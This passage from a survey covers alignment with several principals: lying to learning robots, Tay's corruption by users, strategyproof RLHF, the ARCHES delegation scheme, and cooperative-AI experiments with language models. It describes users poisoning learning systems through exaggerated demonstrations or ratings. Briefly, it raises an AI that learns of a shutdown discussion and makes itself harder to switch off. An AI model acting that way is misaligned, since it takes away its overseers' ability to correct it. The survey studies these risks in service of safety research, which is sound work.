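In the model, each person puts a weight of α on the reward they get while demonstrating and 1 − α on what the robot does afterwards. The version of the theorem for deterministic robots holds when α is small enough. Any reward a person gives up by demonstrating dishonestly then matters little to them, so a demonstration is much like a ballot.

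It can also be possible to remove the incentive to lie when people's preferences have a known shape. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a favourite temperature and like other temperatures less the further they are from it. If each names a favourite and the assistant picks the middle one, nobody can gain by lying. In a later version of the paper, which also appeared as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) mention such restrictions but argue that rewards for real demonstrations are usually too varied to satisfy them. They also set aside payments between the users and the system, which economists often use to encourage honesty.

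### Misleading a robot on a grid

The July paper tested how a lie might work in a 5 × 6 grid whose squares had three kinds of feature. Two simulated humans each gave one 40-step demonstration. The robot pooled the demonstrations as if they came from one person, used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward function, and then did whatever that function scored highest.

One of the humans had the reward parameters (0.9, 1, 0), so he valued the first feature almost as much as the second and did not value the third. The program looked for his best demonstration against each of two partners. His best choice was to demonstrate what he really wanted when his partner's parameters were (1, 0, 0), but not when they were (0, 0, 1). This is probably because the second partner pulled the robot towards something worthless to him, so he had more to gain by pulling the other way.

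Ben lies by exaggerating. With this learning method, the robot matches the average of the features in the demonstrations, so if Ben wants it to spend 20 of its 40 steps on a certain kind of square and his partner spends only 10 there, he can get this by spending 30 there himself. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best such demonstration efficiently, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection against this kind of lie.

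The simulated liar knew exactly what the other human would demonstrate. Real people often lack such precise information, but they don't always need it. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The December paper treats their extreme messages as an example of users exaggerating to shift a compromise. It also notes that the users wanted entertainment while Tay's creators mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person, so the two groups were principals with different aims.

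### A compromise that nobody demonstrates

Fickinger and colleagues found another difficulty, which arises even if everyone is honest. They studied a robot that watches people choose among several options for a while and then commits to one. Each person knows what every option is worth to them, but the robot sees only the choices. Its regret is the welfare lost compared with choosing the best option every time.

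With one perfectly rational human, the regret is zero, because the human always chooses the best option and the robot copies it. With several humans, the regret can grow at least in proportion to time. In the heating example, the assistant sees Ana choose cold and Ben choose warm. Neither ever chooses mild, so the assistant can't learn from their choices how much they would like it. If it commits to cold, the couple lose 3 points a night, or 30 after ten nights and 300 after a hundred.

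The December paper gives an equally simple case, in which two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option is nobody's favourite, but its total value of 0.8 is higher than the 0.6 for either of the others. Watching the two for longer doesn't help, because they keep making the same choices. In the one-human game, the robot only needs to learn the person's favourite, but here it also has to learn how much each person values their second and third choices.

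### Making lies expensive

People often have to live with the results of what they demonstrate. If Ana pretends to love a warm house while the assistant is learning, she has to put up with the heat. Fickinger and colleagues asked how far this would keep people honest.

The main example is a vote with three people and three options, in which the option with the most votes wins and chance breaks ties. Each person's values for the three options add up to 1. A voter can gain by lying only when the other two vote for that voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth one third to the voter on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win. The voter therefore gains by lying when the second choice is worth more than one third.

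If voting means using the option once, the voter also receives its value. An honest vote is then worth the value of the first choice plus one third, and a lie is worth twice the value of the second choice. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie on a ballot, because 0.4 is more than one third. The same person would be honest in a demonstration, because 0.5 + 0.333 is more than 0.8. Someone with values of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.1 would still lie in a demonstration, because 0.88 is more than 0.46 + 0.333.

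The two versions of the paper report the overall effect differently. The July version gives 1/9 as the share of possible preferences for which a person could gain by lying on a ballot but not in a demonstration. The December version says that the share for which a person could gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9, which matches the two conditions above. Demonstrations with real consequences therefore remove two thirds of the opportunities to gain by lying in this small example, but they may not remove as large a share in a larger one.

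The problem disappears when people have enough at stake in the demonstration. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. Someone who demonstrates anything but their favourite loses at least 1 point, and can gain at most 10 from the robot's later behaviour. The December paper proves that if people care more than ten times as much about the demonstration as about what the robot does next, nobody gains by lying under any rule. This is a demanding condition, since people usually hope to use a robot for much longer than they spend training it.

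Even if people demonstrated honestly, the assistant would learn nothing about mild. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which the assistant carries out a person's choice only the first time they make it. Someone who prefers to have good things sooner will work down from their favourite to their least favourite, which reveals their whole ranking. The assistant gives an option 1 point for each person who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second and 1/3 for each who ranks it third. Half the time it then picks an option with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it picks any option with equal probability.

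For Ana and Ben, cold and warm score 4/3 each and mild scores 1, so the assistant would choose mild only about 30% of the time, less often than either of the others, although mild has the highest total. The procedure guarantees that, with M options, the best possible welfare is at most a constant times √(M log M) times the robot's average result. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it weakens as the number of options grows.

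### What the models take as given

In all this work, somebody has already decided how to combine the principals' interests. Critch and Russell leave the starting weights to a negotiation that they don't model. Fickinger and colleagues add the principals' rewards together for most of their results. In the voting example and the model of repeated choices, they also assume that each person's rewards have the same total. This puts the rewards on a common scale, which can't be inferred from people's behaviour. Ana's and Ben's numbers fit this assumption because each set adds up to 16.

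Both models also fix the list of principals. Neither has a rule for what to do when Chloe moves in and wants a say, or for deciding whether a guest's comfort should count. The two lines of work have not been fully combined, either. Negotiable reinforcement learning allows people to have different beliefs but assumes the machine knows their utilities. In the multi-principal games, the machine has to learn what people want, but the models leave out differences in their beliefs.

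In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) tried to combine people's preferences without putting their rewards on a common scale. They gave each person a separate reward function in one Markov decision process, but used voting rules instead of adding the functions up. One rule scores a policy by the share of all possible policies that each person likes less.

If the assistant may choose settings at random, the possible policies for the heating are all the mixtures of cold, mild and warm. Ana prefers mild to 60% of these mixtures, and Ben prefers it to about 78%, so mild scores 1.38. Cold and warm score 1 each, because each is one person's best policy and the other's worst. Doubling Ana's numbers would not change these scores. Another of their rules limits what a majority can impose by requiring that no group of 60% of the people all prefer more than 40% of the possible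 policies to the one chosen.

This approach improves on a sum whose result depends on arbitrary numbers. It still needs a judgment about how people compare, since it treats a given share of the possible policies as equally important to everyone. Alamdari and colleagues also assume that the machine has learned each person's preferences accurately, so they leave out the problem of people lying about them.

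*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) took up that problem for systems that learn from people's ratings. It shows that under one recent method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about. It then uses Gibbard's theorem to prove that with k raters, a method that never rewards lying can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 10% for ten raters.

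To do better, they assume, roughly, that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour separately. They estimate how much each rater values a feature and take the median. If three raters value it at 2, 3 and 10, the median is 3, and it stays 3 if the last rater claims 1,000, while the average would rise from 5 to 335. Under this assumption, the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more data, provided the data cover enough of what the system might do.

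Researchers have also begun to test language models on tasks with several principals. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that maximizes a weighted sum of its users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. The weights come from outside the model. The tests measure whether the assistant follows rules that somebody has already set. In one test, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it, and the assistant has to decide which instructions to accept and carry them out.

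The interfaces Yang and colleagues tested have only one "user" role, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into it with names attached. Conflict between users made nearly all of the 26 models less accurate at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. On another task, the best model found a meeting time that suited everyone in 80.1% of cases. Newer models may do better, but a higher score would still show only that the assistant is good at applying somebody else's priorities.

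*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a September 2026 review, looked for methods that carry several people's preferences and negotiated limits through to a final plan. It found none that had reliably produced feasible and equitable plans.

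## Counting humans and AI systems: the delegation frameworks

The formal models with several humans still had only one AI system. Andrew Critch had worked on some of those models, and David Krueger had helped write the reward-modelling plan for "aligning a single agent to a single user". In June 2020 they published a long report, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", or ARCHES, which counts AI systems as well as humans.

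Critch and Krueger examined 29 directions for technical research that might make human extinction less likely. They worried most about what they called prepotent AI, meaning technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was running, even if they all wanted to. It would not have to outthink people at everything. A virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that replicated quickly enough might overwhelm civilization in a similar way. The damage might also come from many interacting systems that serve different owners, which a model with one human and one machine can't represent.

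### Delegation instead of alignment

Critch and Krueger use "delegation" to describe people handing a task to one or more AI systems. They preferred the word to "alignment" because it is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means with several people. "Alignment" is also ambiguous when there are several systems. Suppose Ana's assistant turns the heating down every time Ben's turns it up. Each assistant is aligned with its own user, but together they keep switching the boiler on and off all night, and "alignment" could refer to how each assistant serves its user or to how the two assistants work together. Talking about delegation also keeps responsibility with people and doesn't require anyone to think of an AI system as having a point of view.

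They sort delegation into four categories, always giving the number of humans first.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | Ana lives alone and has one heating assistant |
| Single/multi | Ana has separate assistants for the heating, the shopping and the locks |
| Multi/single | Ana and Ben share one heating assistant |
| Multi/multi | Two self-driving cars, each with its own passenger, meet at a junction |

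Using several AI systems creates problems of its own, even with one person in charge. Critch and Krueger compare shutting down a group of AI systems to sick leave at a hospital. One doctor can safely stay home, but if every doctor does so on the same day, patients may die. A shutdown procedure that is safe for each system separately may therefore be dangerous if they all shut down at once.

A united, well-organized institution counts as a single stakeholder, so the category depends on how people make decisions rather than how many of them there are. Critch and Krueger don't specify when an institution qualifies, so a researcher can turn a multi/single problem into an easier single/single one by assuming the institution is united.

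### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger subdivide each category by three things people need to be able to do. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when the other two fail. They illustrate these with Alice, a chief executive, and her employee Bob. Alice needs some idea of what Bob can do, and she has to explain her wishes in a way he will understand. If he starts to behave erratically, she needs to be able to cancel his building pass or fire him. They class unplugging a machine as control because it overrides every other instruction, though it could also be described as an instruction to stop.

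This makes twelve kinds of problem, and the report doesn't cover them evenly. Twelve of its 29 research directions concern one person and one system, eight concern one person and several systems, and only nine concern several people. Critch and Krueger objected to stopping at single/single research, but they called the single/single problem the "first and simplest prerequisite" for integrating highly intelligent AI into society and expected progress on it to help with the rest.

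They also separated the benefits of doing research from the benefits of using its results. Suppose researchers work out how to make a powerful system serve one person well, and several companies then sell such systems to different customers. As soon as the systems are released, they are in a multi/multi situation that nobody designed them for. The research can help scientists who study the harder cases but still harm the public if the products arrive before those scientists finish.

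### Several people in charge of one system

Critch and Krueger thought that sharing a powerful system could make everyone safer. Rival teams have less reason to race if the loser still gets some say over the winner's system. A group willing to risk public safety for its political aims will also find this harder if a second group with different aims has to agree. But the partners might collude against everyone else or talk each other into a false consensus.

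Most tools that help one person understand a system will also help a committee, so the report lists only one new comprehension problem, privacy. A committee member who suspects that the system has gone wrong may be reluctant to propose a shutdown if the system could find out and make itself harder to switch off. Besides ordinary security, Critch and Krueger suggest designing the system to behave the same way whether or not it has seen the committee's private discussions. They borrow the mathematics from research on discrimination, which has ways to stop a fact such as someone's race from affecting a program's decisions. If the system never acts on leaked secrets, though, the committee may not notice the leaks, and an attacker could later remove the restraint.

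A system may also need to predict what the committee would decide, because instructions leave out details. Predicting what the members would agree on after a much longer meeting would also save time. Researchers might do this by fitting a model of several negotiating agents to the committee's past behaviour. Such a model would partly give a group the kind of idealized "want" that Christiano had in mind for one person. It could not give Ana, Ben and Chloe a single answer about dinner, though, because their result depends on which pair of dishes they vote on first. Predicting the committee's decisions also conflicts with its privacy, as Critch and Krueger acknowledge, and a system that can predict a committee's discussions can more easily manipulate them.

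When people disagree about facts, a system might help them talk it through. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't "agree to disagree" if they start with the same probabilities, update them perfectly, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, meaning each knows them, knows the other knows, and so on. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such people can get within a margin ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits of information, or roughly 100 bits for a margin of ten percentage points and 10,000 for one point. If Ana and Ben give different odds of snow because they have read different forecasts, a conversation should bring them closer. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply if they started from different assumptions, though later work shows there is a limit to how far apart they can end up.

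Critch and Krueger imagine using such a service for two AI teams that each expect to win a race. If a trusted mediator could get them to agree on who would probably win, they might merge and give the likely winner slightly more influence. A mediator that prioritized agreement over truth could lead both teams into the same mistake.

Some disagreements will remain after any amount of discussion, and the parties will still need a plan they can all accept. The report suggests weighting their reward functions, as Harsanyi did, or using Critch and Russell's theorem when the parties' beliefs differ. It also proposes borrowing from auctions in which bidders never regret bidding honestly. In the heating example, this could mean treating the points as dollars and having the assistant charge each person for the loss they cause the other.

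- If both are honest, the assistant chooses mild. Ben gets 7 instead of the 9 he would have had if only his wishes counted, so Ana pays 2. Mild is worth 6 to her, which leaves her with 4.
- If Ana pretends that mild is worth only 1 to her, the assistant chooses cold. Ben now loses the full 9, so Ana pays 9 for something worth 10 and is left with 1.

The lie that got Ana her way in the assistance game now costs her 3 dollars. But the method requires people to put a price on everything they want, and the same wish counts for more when it comes from someone who can afford to pay more.

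The simplest arrangement for control is a system that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Two institutes might also give each other some power over how they use a new technology. Critch and Krueger thought that some systems should stop when any one overseer says so, and others only when all of them agree. Both rules appear in the earlier table of off switches. If every partner has a veto, they may use it so often that the system is not worth sharing. Once society depends on a system, anyone who can turn it off can make a powerful threat.

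These are all proposals, mostly adapted from other fields, and the report tests none of them.

### Why one human and one machine would not last

Critch and Krueger had a further reason to look beyond the single/single case, which was that they expected it to be brief. Suppose somebody finds a way for one person or institution to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system. They argue as follows:

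- Outsiders will want to own the system or share control of it, because it could affect them so much.
- Its creators may fall out over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the matter.
- The creators can make money by copying the system and selling the copies.
- Other research groups will see what it can do, and will have both scientific and commercial reasons to build their own.

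More people can become involved in controlling an AI system when outsiders seek a say in it or its creators disagree. The number of systems can also grow, because the creators may sell copies and others may imitate the original. The "multiplicity thesis" is the conclusion that, soon after the first success in delegating to an AI system, others will probably have reasons to share control of the system or replicate it.

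This is a claim about incentives, and people don't always get what they have reason to want. An owner might keep a powerful system secret. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave some reasons to expect owners to sell instead. They would earn money and learn from their customers, and the public and politicians would resent them for hoarding the technology. This describes the present market for language models well. The argument is less convincing for a system that is worth more to its owner as a private advantage than as a product, although outsiders would then want a share of control even more.

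If the thesis is right, people will need a way to manage many powerful systems with many owners. Critch and Krueger set out two views of whether people could do this without new technical work. On the optimistic view, ordinary diplomacy and institutions would be enough, as they were for the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals. Another example is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy yet manages the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus and running code".

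On the pessimistic view, technology moves faster than people can adapt to it, as it did in the flash crash of 2010. In the First World War, commanders had not worked out how to fight a war with machine guns and mustard gas, and enormous numbers of people died. Critch and Krueger also ask what would happen if, ten years from now, half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

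The flash crash is the closest example to their worry, because each trading algorithm worked for one firm and the harm came from how the algorithms interacted. But none of the examples shows that computer scientists could have prevented a disaster by preparing for it. Critch and Krueger don't claim to know which view is right, but they conclude that it would be wise to think through multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world needs the answers. This is hard to dispute, but researchers can't work out from it how much single/single work to give up.

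### Scores out of ten

Five months later, Critch scored ten research areas by how much new work in each would help "existential safety", which he defined as preventing AI from posing risks at least as serious as human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had deferred to almost nobody else's judgment. The middle column of the table gives the simplest situation to which he thought each area applies, and "zero" means the area need not involve humans.

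| Research area | Humans/AI systems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | Zero/single | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 |
| Minimizing side effects | Single/single | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 |
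| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 |

The areas that involve several people all score 6 or more, but the four single/single areas range from 1 to 8, so the number of humans doesn't fully explain the scores. Critch also considered how people would use the research. He expected companies to use preference learning, which works out what people want, mainly to sell products and advertisements. He thought they would fund that research anyway, and that it would bring powerful systems to market sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them.

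He valued research that could meet what he called governance demands, meaning public pressure for technology to have properties such as being fair or not causing human extinction. Companies can dismiss such a demand as impossible if nobody knows how to satisfy it, so computer scientists make regulation easier by finding out how in advance. Computational social choice uses algorithms to turn individual views into group decisions. It scores highly because he thought many AI systems would soon act too quickly for people to supervise, and other algorithms would have to hold them to account. Accountability research might lead people to ask why a technology company can develop dangerous software in private when a drug company can't do the same with viruses. Interpretability scores 8, even though one person can use it on one model, because it might let rival countries inspect each other's AI systems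 and so make treaties possible.

The scores also depend on where Critch drew the boundaries, since he put two papers about how a machine can find out what a human wants in different areas. He listed the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a good example of human-robot interaction, which gets 6 because he thought working with robots makes researchers pay attention to real people. He put a 2017 paper by Christiano and others, on learning from human preferences, in an area that gets 1.

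Rohin Shah objected in the comments that preference learning would help to meet governance demands. If the public wants AI systems to be fair, somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as fair and then train systems to behave that way. Research on how machines learn from people's judgments produced methods for doing this. The objection is a good one, and it suggests that Critch's score of 1 is too low even on his own terms.

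### Christiano's reply

Critch had written that alignment research, which usually involves one person and one system, was "generally unhelpful" to existential safety except for what it teaches the people who do it. Christiano answered in several comments. His basic argument for alignment was that AI systems might competently do things nobody wants, and that this is less likely if developers can control what their systems are trying to do, however many people and systems there are.

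Part of the dispute was about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they wait until it is reliable enough. If the standard is 6 out of 10, better research gets the product to 6 sooner, but customers still receive a 6. Christiano thought that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If they release a product once its reliability and speed scores add up to 10, research that raises reliability from 6 to 7 lets them release it with a speed of 3 instead of 4, and customers get a safer product. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he treated it as the only factor, but neither he nor Christiano offered data.

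They also disagreed about what happens after someone solves the single/single problem. Christiano described two ways society could get from there to a solution for everyone. In the first, companies and governments could use aligned AI just as individuals do, since people already know how to form organizations. In the second, AI systems that represent individuals could take part in existing institutions, such as markets and democracies.

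Critch feared that a world full of aligned systems would become too complicated for people to understand or hold to account. Christiano answered that AI could help people understand and change their society. Making AI do this well, he said, also seems to be a single/single problem, because the AI would be representing people's interests. He added that people can directly improve laws and institutions that can't cope, though he doubted that computer scientists are the best people to do it. He thought this work was among the most important in the world, but it did not look to him like research on computational social choice.

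Critch replied some months later that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society safer, and might only hasten a destructive outcome. To illustrate, suppose a hundred factory owners each have a perfectly aligned assistant. Every owner can adopt a process that earns them 2 and costs each of the other 99 owners 0.1 in pollution. Each assistant recommends it, since its owner gains 2 whatever the others do. When all hundred adopt it, each owner gains 2 but loses 9.9, ending up 7.9 worse off, and better assistants would only bring about this result sooner.

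Christiano's second route offers an answer, since the assistants could also help the owners negotiate a ban worth 7.9 to each of them. Their success depends on how quickly they can agree and whether each can check that the others are complying. Critch therefore wanted systems to be transparent, and visibly fair and beneficial to outsiders, from the start. He did not want to build systems that fit badly into society and hope they would later realize their users wanted something better. He thought his approach was necessary to bring the risk of an existential disaster below about 3% or 1%.

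Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, pointed out a weakness in Christiano's first route. If a government wants to serve its citizens with an AI system built for one user, somebody has to combine the citizens' wishes by hand and decide what to tell the system. A powerful system could magnify any mistake they make, and whoever hijacks the controls would gain enormous power. Christiano thought it unlikely, and probably undesirable, that a state would let an AI system's aggregation procedure replace it. He may well be right, but then his route works only as well as the state's own procedures for combining its citizens' wishes.

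The two men agreed on more than the scores suggest. Critch called single/single work a good first step, and Christiano accepted that many important problems would remain after it. They disagreed about whether existing institutions with aligned AI could handle those problems, and about how much technical research could add. Christiano suspected this was because they estimated the sizes of the various risks differently. Critch's follow-up post supports this, since he put most of his probability of AI-caused extinction on society-wide failures, in processes that would continue regardless of which companies or machines took part.

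Critch seems right that systems can serve their users perfectly and still harm everyone, as the factory owners show. This point does not justify the low score for preference learning, which also depends on his doubtful assumption that companies use better methods only to release products earlier. Another commenter, Nisan, noted that single/single alignment might be required for some multi-person systems, such as one that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third.

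### Direct and social alignment

In the same comments, Kosoy drew a similar distinction between "atomic" alignment, for one system and one user, and "social" alignment, for all AI systems and society as a whole. She feared that a small minority might gain absolute power if atomic alignment succeeded and social alignment failed.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, used the language of economics to distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The principal can thus be either the operator or society at large, and they thought earlier writing on alignment had not distinguished the two clearly enough.

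They give two examples. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out the applicants' race to avoid bias. The program makes biased decisions anyway, because names, addresses and schools contain clues to race. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a system that keeps people on a social network for as long as possible. When he discovers that it also increases political polarization, he changes nothing. His system does what he wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

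In Critch and Krueger's scheme, Mark and his system would be single/single delegation, because the categories count the people who delegate. Korinek and Balwit count everyone affected. A friend on Ana's sofa who never touches the thermostat matters for social alignment but doesn't change the delegation category. The wider count is better for identifying harm to bystanders, but it is less useful for deciding who should be able to give the system orders or turn it off.

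Treating society as the principal also brings back the problem of giving many people one objective. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal version based on a social welfare function, but concede that it can't be achieved in practice. They settle for a partial ranking, in which society judges some outcomes to be better than others and leaves the rest unranked. Korinek and Balwit expect social alignment to need outside pressure from norms, laws, markets and the design of the technology, because operators like Mark may not want to change.

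The term "single-single" also appears in legal scholarship. Noam Kolt uses it in "Governing AI Agents" (2025), an article that applies the economics of principals and agents, and the common law of agency, to AI systems that carry out tasks for people.

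## Cooperative AI: many agents with different principals

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) set out a research programme that covers multi/multi delegation, six months after Critch and Krueger's report named it. Dafoe, Hughes and their colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, wanted AI researchers to study cooperation alongside economists, biologists and political scientists, who had worked on it for much longer.

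### What counts as a cooperation problem

Dafoe and colleagues define a cooperation problem as a situation in which agents, whether people, machines, companies or countries, could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. The definition excludes only pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. AI had won many of its most famous victories in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Using a rough keyword sort, Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

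They name four capabilities that cooperation may require, and illustrate them with small games.

- **Understanding.** Two researchers each choose a problem to work on. One will only enjoy the first problem, and the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know what the first one wants, they may end up working apart.
- **Communication.** Two hunters each get 1 if they hunt a stag together and 0 if they settle for hares, but someone who hunts a stag alone loses 1.2. Going after the stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the other will come is above about 55%. Saying "stag" is enough to solve this, since a hunter who expects company has no reason to do anything else.
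- **Commitment.** A driver is waiting for a parking space and blocking the road. The driver would let other cars pass if they could make a binding promise not to take the space.
- **Institutions.** Norms, laws, reputation systems and markets can change the game so that cooperating pays.

Talk is less useful when interests conflict. If two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, both will announce that they are going straight, and neither has much reason to believe the other. A driver who could visibly lock the steering wheel would win, but if both did this, they would crash. So the ability to make commitments can cause disasters as well as prevent them.

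Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in *Nature* in May 2021. They argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, described the comment in the Alignment Newsletter as a proposal to build systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action rather than autonomous systems.

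The comment also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all of humanity". The Center on Emerging Risk Research committed $15 million to start it. The foundation and several partners have since offered up to $10 million more for work on the risks that arise when many agents deployed by different people and companies interact.

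### Two loyal assistants

Suppose Ana and Ben live in separate flats that share a hot-water tank. Each has an assistant that serves only its own principal and controls how much hot water to draw. An assistant can hold back or take as much as possible. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with Ana's number first.

| | Ben's assistant holds back | Ben's assistant grabs |
|---|---|---|
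| Ana's assistant holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's assistant grabs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The assistants choose once, at the same time. If Ben's assistant holds back, Ana's gets her 5 by grabbing or 3 by holding back. If Ben's grabs, Ana's gets her 1 by grabbing or 0 by holding back. Grabbing is better for Ana either way, and the same is true for Ben, so both assistants grab. Ana and Ben get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both assistants had held back.

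This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interests. Each assistant has understood and obeyed its principal, so, as with the polluting factory owners, better alignment with each principal would not help.

Less loyal assistants would do better. If each maximized the sum of Ana's and Ben's values, both would hold back, because holding back raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other assistant holds back, and from 2 to 5 if it grabs. But Ana could then raise her own result from 3 to 5 by switching to a loyal assistant, and Ben could do the same.

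Talking doesn't help, because an assistant that promises to hold back still does better by grabbing. If Ana's assistant binds itself to hold back whatever happens, Ben's will grab and leave Ana with nothing. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a conditional commitment works. If Ana's assistant can bind itself to hold back if and only if Ben's does, Ben's assistant gets 3 by holding back and 1 by grabbing, so it holds back.

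A contract can do the same. Suppose the numbers are dollars and the building's manager enforces a rule. If one assistant grabs while the other holds back, the one that grabs must pay the other's principal $3.

| | Ben's assistant holds back | Ben's assistant grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Ana's assistant grabs | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now worth 3 to Ana whatever Ben's assistant does, while grabbing is worth only 2 or 1. Both assistants therefore hold back, and nobody pays. Any payment above $2 would have this effect. Each assistant has a reason to sign even if it serves only its own principal, since the contract raises that principal's result from 1 to 3.

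Repetition can also keep the assistants cooperating without a contract. Suppose each assistant holds back until the other grabs, then grabs every day after that. The first to grab gains 2 that day and loses 2 on every later day. If the chance of another day is always at least 50%, there will be at least one later day on average, so the expected loss at least cancels the gain.

Unlike the compromises in the earlier heating example, the agreement to hold back avoids comparing Ana's points with Ben's, because both of them prefer 3 points to 1. But suppose the assistants could agree on either of two timetables, one worth 4 to Ana and 2 to Ben and the other worth 2 to Ana and 4 to Ben. Ana and Ben would both prefer either timetable to getting 1 each, but they would disagree about which to use. An enforceable contract would make either timetable possible, but the assistants would still need a way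 to choose between them.

### One principal for each agent

Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as "vertical" coordination between a person and a machine, in which the person's wishes have priority. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" coordination between two or more principals, whose preferences all count. It takes what each agent wants as given, so making Ana's assistant want what she wants is mostly outside the programme, which studies how her assistant interacts with Ben's.

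The programme no longer assumes that the world contains only one principal. But in its simplest models, including all the games above, each agent still has one set of payoffs, and so at most one principal. These models add the relationship between agents. If Ana and Ben shared a flat and an assistant, the assistant would enter the hot-water game as a single player with one set of payoffs, which assumes that someone has already settled their disagreement about the thermostat.

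Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, use "principal" for an individual, a group or some other entity, so they too allow one agent's principal to have many members. They also write that the vast majority of safety research had dealt with one AI system, and often implicitly with one human, which is further evidence of how common the single-principal assumption had been. Like Critch and Krueger, they were arguing for more work on the alternative.

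There are exceptions. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual who wants to cooperate from that of a planner who wants a whole population to do well. A planner might set congestion charges, or design a navigation app that spreads drivers across several routes. The paper also covers voting rules, fair division and other methods from social choice theory.

A mediator is another exception, because it makes decisions for several parties at once. Suppose a mediator for the hot water announces that it will hold back for both assistants if both delegate to it, and grab for the one that delegates if only one does. If Ben's assistant delegates, Ana gets 3 if hers delegates too and 1 if hers grabs by itself, because the mediator then grabs for Ben. If Ben's assistant grabs by itself, Ana gets 1 either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than grabbing, and it is better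 if the other side delegates.

Hammond and colleagues also consider having one agent act for several principals from the start, and call this a partial solution. If Ana and Ben gave up their assistants and let one system run the tank, no second assistant could grab. But the system would need a rule for respecting both their wishes, which is the problem studied in multi-principal assistance games. Ana and Ben would also each have to trust the system enough to give up an assistant that served only them.

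### Do language models keep their bargains?

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether commitments help language models in practice. The larger one, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), put six models into four dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about undercutting a competitor's price, a game about trusting someone with an investment, and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. *CoopEval* ran every combination of models three times, which required more than 50,000 decisions.

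They compared the unchanged games with several ways of supporting cooperation. In the versions with mediators and contracts, the models proposed the terms and voted on which proposal to use. The table shows average results on a scale from 0% (everyone acts selfishly) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulated population in which higher-scoring models gradually replace the others.

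| Version of the game | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7% | 2% |
| Many rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with a record of their past behaviour | 32% | not measured |
| New partners, with a longer record that also covers their past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

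Without help, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always chose the selfish action. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, each of these approaches except the shorter record can support full cooperation among perfectly rational players, and they have a similar result for the shorter record. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because everyone acting selfishly is also a stable outcome. In practice, the models did much better with some approaches than with others.

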